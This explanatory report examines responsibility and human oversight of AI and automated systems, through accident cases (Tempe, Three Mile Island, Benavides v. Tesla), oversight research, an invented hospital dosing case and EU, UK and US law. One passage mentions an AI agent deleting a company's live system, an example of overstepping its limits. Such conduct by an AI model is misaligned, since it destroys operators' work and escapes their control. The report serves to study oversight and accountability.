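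This analysis selectively reviews other research and includes no experiment, so it can't show how often operators lose the ability to object. FleetScape supports part of it. With 15 drones, pilots intervened less because they lacked time, even though they could still take control of any drone. A larger fleet can therefore take away a person's practical control even when the interface still allows them to intervene.

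Some of this loss is unavoidable with a swarm. Nobody can judge every turn that 40 drones make, and drones that waited for approval would search less ground. Longo asks for conditions in which people can notice what matters and respond to it, rather than for continuous control. For the firefighter, that means being able to change where the swarm searches and whom it helps first, while leaving the flying to the drones. An emergency service could check this in a drill by telling some operators about the cellar and timing how long a drone takes to get there.

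## Who should answer when an agent errs?

Suppose the firefighter confirms the swarm's next search area, and two people drown in the cellar she was worried about. The log records the decision under her name. "Who is responsible?" can mean five different things here. The swarm's ranking, the flood and her confirmation all helped cause the deaths. The emergency service had a duty to give operators a way to check such doubts. Blame requires failing in a duty without a good excuse, so an engineer who knew that the sensors could not see into cellars and told nobody is to blame. The town may owe the families compensation even if nobody is to blame. And the firefighter may have to explain what she saw and why she confirmed, even if her explanation clears her.

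People easily confuse causing an error with being to blame for it. The person who clicked last is easy to identify as a cause, so they tend to look like the one to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who take the blame for a system's failure although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

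One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter that clogged at the start of the accident.

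Rules for certifying aircraft autopilots can have a similar effect. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators are wrongly blamed.

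### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

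| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause before any braking, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
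| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

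Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records showed her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone while the programme played on the passenger seat. Either way, she was not watching the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

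Vasquez's case is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have seen the road and reached the brake. But Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras pointed at drivers, and the company had rewarded Vasquez for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber also had no safety division. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation.

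The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These are findings about causes, since the NTSB does not assign blame.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so it passed the question of Uber's liability to another county. In March 2019, that county's attorney found no basis for charging the company. The office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her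 to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez probably deserved some blame, since watching the road was her main task, but her blame doesn't reduce Uber's. If two guards each leave a gate unlocked, both are at fault for the burglary. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state, but no criminal court ruled on its decision to remove the second employee. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere, it changed three things that it had also controlled before the crash: it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

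### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person needs four things to reduce the risks of an AI system. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation and about what would help. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

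A person with no causal power over an outcome can't fairly be blamed for it. If a pharmacist's "hold" button doesn't work, pressing it is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. But she can still be at fault if she knew the button was broken and told nobody.

Ignorance excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have avoided it. The pharmacist isn't to blame for missing a laboratory result that the software hid from her, but she is to blame if the result was on her screen and she didn't read it. The reviewers at Minab would have had to check more than an outdated record to find out that the site was a school.

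When an overseer loses self-control, blame likewise depends on who caused the loss. Sterz and colleagues note that watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. If a hospital makes a pharmacist review orders for 12 hours without a break, the hospital is largely to blame when her attention lapses in the eleventh hour, but she is largely to blame if it lapses because she came to work drunk.

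These conditions would excuse too many people if we applied them only to the final moment. A second before the crash, it was too late for Vasquez to do much. But when she looked away, she could still brake, she knew her job was to watch the road, and she could have chosen to watch it. A fair judgement has to consider such earlier choices. Uber's managers had even more power and knowledge when they made theirs, and they had months to think.

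Bad intentions don't excuse an overseer. A pharmacist may have power, knowledge and self-control but still approve every order so that she can go home early. She is then responsible for the harm that follows. If the hospital pays her by the number of orders she approves, it shares the blame. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't exclude people with ill intent, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

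### Is there a responsibility gap?

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. The developer could not predict what a system that learns from data would do in a particular case, the operator could not check or stop it in time, and a machine cannot deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a version for AI agents, in which no one controls the whole chain of causes, the agent acts faster than people can intervene, and existing norms assume that humans make decisions one after another.

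*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that medicine can assign duties for AI as it does for any other complex technology. The designer answers for the AI's design and performance, the physician and the institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the physician answers for acting on its output. After an accident, investigators ask who failed in their duties, even if the AI behaved in a way nobody expected. Medsker and Virmani partly agree. When an agent deletes a company's live system, they trace the deletion to the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. People can know that an agent will get some orders wrong, and limit the damage, without predicting which ones.

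This reply works well for duties, compensation and explanations, all of which people can assign in advance. It doesn't always work for blame. If everyone did their duty and a patient still died from an error nobody could reasonably have foreseen, nobody is to blame, just as with an unforeseeable side effect of a drug. The family can still receive compensation and an explanation.

Assigning duties in advance can also build a moral crumple zone into the rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written division of liability. The developers are liable for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they failed to correct. The hospital is responsible for training staff and keeping logs, and clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is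 liable for the harm. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, a review decides how to share the liability. An unsure clinician therefore risks less liability by agreeing with the AI.

A better rule would match each person's liability to what they could control. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, said in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the manager who has one pharmacist review 300 orders per shift would answer for that decision, and the pharmacist would answer only for the checks she could realistically make.

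### How people divide the blame

Many people also blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice. The mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them gave some of the fault to the AI.

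The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked for the blame to be divided again. Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 27 to 73 percent moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is wide partly because the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so the AI's share had to go to the other parties. Still, even a small shift to the victim could matter, since under some legal rules a victim with any share of the fault receives nothing.

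Mentioning another person in an account of an error can also change who gets the blame. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), introducing a developer lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left ratings of the AI largely unchanged. An operator may therefore look more guilty in a news report that omits the developer.

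Earlier studies disagree on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. People also separate blame from payment. Participants in a study by Lima and colleagues held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Hans found that real jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which may help an operator whose employer is also on trial.

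Professionals are divided over how much responsibility they should bear when an AI system errs. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41 percent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

An interface can change how responsible its operator feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action each time. An AI system blocked the options it classified as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, whereas those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option didn't hold the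 developer any more responsible than the others did.

A designer could exploit this result by adding a useless second option that makes operators feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices because they give the operator no more real control. In their study, the participants were not professionals and nobody could get hurt.

### Careful or defensive?

Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain a decision could make reviewers check more carefully, but could also make them choose whatever is easiest to defend. For example, a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through.

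In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people.

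Experiments with mock jurors suggest why physicians might follow AI advice to protect themselves from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. A physician who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow advice that she doubts. The experiments did not test whether physicians do so.

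A hospital can avoid making agreement with the agent the safer choice by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions, including both approvals and overrides. It should tell reviewers in advance that they may have to explain any decision, and assess how they decided as well as whether they were right. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking mainly under these conditions, and when people don't know which answer their audience prefers.

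### A wrong dose

In an invented case, a hospital agent orders the blood thinner enoxaparin for a man who weighs 80 kilograms, at 80 milligrams twice a day. That is a standard treatment dose, but a laboratory result from 7 a.m. shows that his kidneys are failing, so he should receive 80 milligrams only once a day. At 9 a.m. the agent uses the previous day's result, because the hospital's connection to the laboratory updates only every 12 hours. A physician signs the order, a pharmacist releases the drug, and the man has a serious bleed the following night.

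| | Controlled | Knew | Could have stopped the error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent selects and checks results | That the agent didn't check how old a result was, which the manual mentioned | Making the agent refuse old results |
| Hospital | The data connection, the staffing, the screens and the agent's permissions | What the manual said, and that the connection was slow | Blocking high-risk orders without a fresh result |
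| Prescriber | The signature | That the man's kidneys were getting worse, because she had examined him that morning | Changing the dose |
| Pharmacist | The release of the drug | The dose, his weight and the old result, which her screen showed without a date | Holding the order, but she saw no reason to |

All four contributed to the bleed, and all four should have to explain their part. The hospital deserves the most blame, because it knew about both halves of the problem and had months to fix them. The developer also deserves some. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, states that developers must warn users about known limits. This developer did so in the manual, but it could have built in a simple check, which would have been much better than a written warning.

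The prescriber knew enough to catch the error, but how much blame she deserves depends on whether she had two minutes for the order or ten seconds. The pharmacist could have stopped the drug but didn't have the information she needed, so she isn't to blame unless her instructions told her to look up the latest kidney result herself. The hospital could compensate the man immediately and settle the developer's share later, so he doesn't have to prove which of them was at fault.

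Different facts would lead to a different answer. If the pharmacist's screen had shown the new result in red, she would deserve much of the blame for releasing the dose. If the developer had concealed the flaw, the hospital would deserve less.

Before the agent goes live, the hospital could fill in the same table for each serious error it can think of. If it expects the pharmacist to catch old kidney results but her screen doesn't show their dates, it has found a moral crumple zone and still has time to remove it. The hospital could also name one manager as the agent's owner, with the authority to suspend it.

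### The record an investigator needs

To apply this reasoning to a real accident, an investigator has to know what each person saw and could do at the time. For the wrong dose, the hospital would need to keep the following:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's software version, instructions and permissions that morning | Whether an update or a changed setting contributed |
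| Every value the agent read, with the time of measurement, and every action it took | That it used the previous day's kidney result |
| What each person's screen showed, and when they opened and approved the order | That the pharmacist could not see the new result |
| The number of orders waiting and of staff on duty | How long the prescriber had for each order |
| Earlier warnings and near misses, and who received them | That the hospital knew about the flaw |
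| Decisions about staffing, permissions and data connections, with names and reasons | Who accepted a 12-hour delay, and why |

The last two rows are easy to forget. In Tempe, the car's data showed what the software and the driver did almost to the hundredth of a second. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not. The car's sensors could not record why Uber had removed the second employee, though. A log that covers only the minutes before an accident will mostly contain the operator's mistakes.

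The hospital should also store a copy of these records that neither its staff nor the developer can alter. Records of how long a pharmacist looks at each screen amount to surveillance, so it would be reasonable to open them only for an investigation or an agreed audit.

### Why aviation protects error reports

Even a complete log can fail to show how serious an error was if somebody quietly corrected it. If the pharmacist notices the wrong dose and changes it, she may be the only one who knows how close it came to harming the patient. She is less likely to report the error if doing so could get her or a colleague into trouble.

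A crash in December 1974 showed how deadly such silence can be. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential error-reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. NASA runs it because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers and others report errors, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA usually won't fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. US law separately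 bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which helps separate the investigation of causes from disputes over who pays.

One reason to protect staff who report errors is that fear of punishment makes warnings less likely. Suppose staff in various hospitals catch the same dosing error 30 times before it harms anyone. If they report each case with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of at least one warning is 96 percent. If fear of punishment cuts that probability to 1 percent, the chance drops to 26 percent. Such warnings are especially valuable for AI agents, because many hospitals may run the same model and could see the same error within days. The reports therefore have to reach the developer and the other hospitals as well as the ward manager.

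Protecting individuals who report mistakes will let some careless people escape punishment. But many of their errors would otherwise have stayed secret, and a hospital can still discipline a reckless pharmacist on other evidence. An injured patient should also keep the right to compensation and an explanation, and the protection should not excuse a developer that knew about a dangerous flaw and left it in place. Because people choose what to report, reports can't measure how often an agent errs, so a hospital also needs tests and audits.

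## What do laws and courts require of human oversight?

A hospital can write its own rules about who is responsible for a wrong dose, but those rules don't bind the patient, who can sue. The outcome then depends on what the law required of the developer and the hospital. The EU has passed detailed rules on overseeing AI, but as of December 2026 most of them don't apply yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law's "entry into force" often only starts a transition period. Regulators can enforce a duty only from its date of application.

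The AI Act of 2024 sets human oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what they do, such as dispatching ambulances. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name the provider.

### What the AI Act requires

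Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists what an overseer must be able to do, and the examples on the right apply the list to the sepsis agent.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She can see how old the laboratory results are |
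| Stay aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which the agent was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can cancel an order without asking the physician whose protocol triggered it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button blocks new orders and passes unfinished ones to a clinician |

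The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a ten-minute veto window could satisfy it if that is enough time to intervene. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

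The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant. A hospital whose laboratory connection updates only every 12 hours might breach that duty, because an outdated kidney result is a poor basis for choosing a dose.

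But Article 26 doesn't limit how many orders one pharmacist may review, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator would have to argue that 300 orders per shift left her without the "necessary support". Deployers must also keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. A patient has three years to sue under EU product liability law, so a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete some of the evidence before the patient sues.

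Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. Yet workload, training and working conditions also cause this bias, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, though its text doesn't mention automation bias.

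They also warn that providers may think printing a notice fulfils the duty. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour isn't effective. A provider could also go too far and design a system that encourages overseers to reject its output. The provider would then look compliant, but the deployer and its patients would be harmed when overseers rejected sound orders.

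Enforcement will be hard in either case. One missed error doesn't show that a pharmacist was biased, since careful people miss errors too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps of many decisions. If the log showed 300 approvals at about four seconds each, an expert could reasonably testify that nobody had checked the kidney results. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. If a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, an overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the machine or may think the result is fair.

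### Which duties apply now

The duties for systems such as ambulance dispatch were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

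The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| System | Which EU rules cover its oversight | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dispatches ambulances | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis agent that counts as a high-risk medical device | Articles 14 and 26, unless the Commission limits Article 14 because medical device law protects patients equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot with an AI safety function | The Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
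| Air traffic control agent | Aviation rules, which must take requirements such as Article 14 into account | When the EU adopts those rules |
| Military targeting system | None in the AI Act, which excludes military uses | Never under this Act |

Systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk requirements. If a provider sells even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model under the exemption, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an agent in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many AI agents, but a provider might also delay improving a display because the redesign would make the full requirements apply.

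Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though under the Omnibus they needn't guarantee any particular level. So a hospital must do something today to teach the nurse about her agent, but the AI Act doesn't yet entitle her to a stop button. Older laws on medical devices, workplace safety and negligence still protect her and her patients.

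### What the Machinery Regulation adds for robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

Its requirements are more concrete than those of Article 14. A machine whose control system learns or adapts must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

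The Regulation provides for a remote supervisor for mobile machines that drive themselves, such as warehouse trucks. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and must receive a warning of dangers that need intervention. The remote controls may only start or stop the machine or bring it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function isn't active, so a warehouse truck would have to stay still if a network failure cut off supervision. That is sensible in a warehouse but would have been a poor rule for driverless taxis in San Francisco's intersections.

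The AI Act would have applied to robots directly, but the Omnibus moved them under the Machinery Regulation to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements that reflect Article 14 and several other provisions of the Act, but not Article 26. Unless a robot is also high-risk because of its use, a factory will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to give the robot's supervisor the competence, authority and support that a dispatcher must have. General workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

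### Suing the developer

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate anyone. An injured patient can instead seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI software, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

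Claims are easier to prove than before. The man who bled after the wrong dose of enoxaparin can't know which kidney result the agent used. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

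Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the lack of a way to override an agent could support a presumption of defect. Because of the Act's delay, a patient injured in early 2027 can't rely on a breach of Article 14, which won't yet apply.

The directive's most important rule for human oversight is that the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation when a defect and a third party's error together cause the damage. The developer can't reduce this amount by showing that the pharmacist should have caught the wrong dose, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This removes one financial reason for a developer to add a human reviewer to a poor product.

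The directive covers defective products, not the hospital's own failings, such as understaffing. For those, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national law and would usually have to prove negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Aviation, medicine and weapons

Sector regulators take different views of what a person's involvement is worth. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI by the authority that the person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, covers the first two of these levels:

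| EASA level | Division of work | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assistance | AI supplies information or suggests decisions | Full |
| 2A: Cooperation | AI carries out tasks towards the person's goal, under a fixed division of work | Full |
| 2B: Collaboration | Person and AI pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes | Partial |
| 3: Advanced automation | AI decides and acts by itself | Limited to responding to alerts, or none |

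EASA calls level 2 "human-AI teaming". It expects more as the person gives up authority, including evidence that the person and the system can share an understanding of the situation. This fits the research on situation awareness better than a general requirement for a human in the loop. But the levels describe how much authority a controller should have, and a controller with full formal authority may still not have time to use it, for example when responding takes 35 seconds and the danger is 30 seconds away.

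In the US, clinical software can be exempt from regulation if a human can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. If the software qualifies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't assess it before hospitals use it.

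Under FDA guidance, software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a clinician would have no time to review its reasoning. The agency's 2022 guidance gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a regulated device. In January 2026, the FDA became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. An agent that places orders itself would have trouble qualifying even when the decision isn't time-critical, because it does more than recommend.

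The exemption makes sense for a program that quotes a published guideline, which a physician can look up. It makes less sense for a language model, whose stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. The legal test is whether the software is meant to allow independent review, not how often physicians catch its errors. Trials with planted errors suggest that physicians often miss them.

US weapons policy uses the vaguest standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The judgment may consist of deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon,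 since the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

A flexible standard has advantages, because a ship's defences may have to shoot down several missiles within seconds, and the crew could die if someone had to approve each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

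But the directive is aimed at weapons that choose targets without a person, and people approved the strike at Minab. Software that helps staff compile a target list isn't an autonomous weapon under this definition, however little time the staff have to check each target. The senior review would therefore not have caught the problem. The directive is also an internal policy, so it gives victims' families no right to sue.

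### Benavides v. Tesla

If no rule specifies in advance what an overseer must be able to do, a jury may have to decide after an accident. In August 2025, a jury in Miami divided the fault for a death between a driver and Tesla, whose Autopilot software he was supposed to supervise. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

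On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, which requires a driver's supervision, was steering. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

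The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts as they stood before trial. McGee, the driver, acknowledged knowing that he had to watch the road. He would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding a 45 mph limit. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

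Other facts counted against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no warning and didn't brake. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on country roads like this one. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but neither trained him nor significantly restricted his use.

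The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, together about a third of the $129 million in total losses. McGee had already settled with them. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

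The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups in support of Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief argues that such features were not standard in 2019, that the last could make the car brake dangerously for no reason, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It also warns that companies will leave out safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

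The argument about braking is somewhat persuasive, since a car that brakes for every vehicle parked at the roadside could cause crashes. The argument about suitable roads is weaker. The cruise control already limited its speed on roads that weren't highways, so the car could detect when it wasn't on a highway. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had also recommended that six companies, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla didn't respond. Still, the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that his phone might have distracted him anyway.

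Tesla's appeal may still overturn the verdict. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). By 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

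When fault is shared, how much a manufacturer owes depends on the legal system. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the whole $129 million and have to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive itself provides no punitive damages, so the total would be smaller.

McGee was also a consumer, so the one-third share is a poor guide to what a jury would decide about a hospital. Nobody had selected or trained him, and no employer watched how he used the car. If a nurse had ignored 23 warnings in three months, a jury would ask why the hospital had left her in charge of the agent, and would probably shift some of the fault to the hospital. US courts also often hold that a maker of drugs or medical devices meets its duty to warn patients by warning their physician. A developer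 could use that rule to defend itself when the person overseeing its agent is a professional.

### The UK moves responsibility to a company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of the question of responsibility before any crash. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must then take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, so someone in McGee's position could look for a phone without committing a driving offence.

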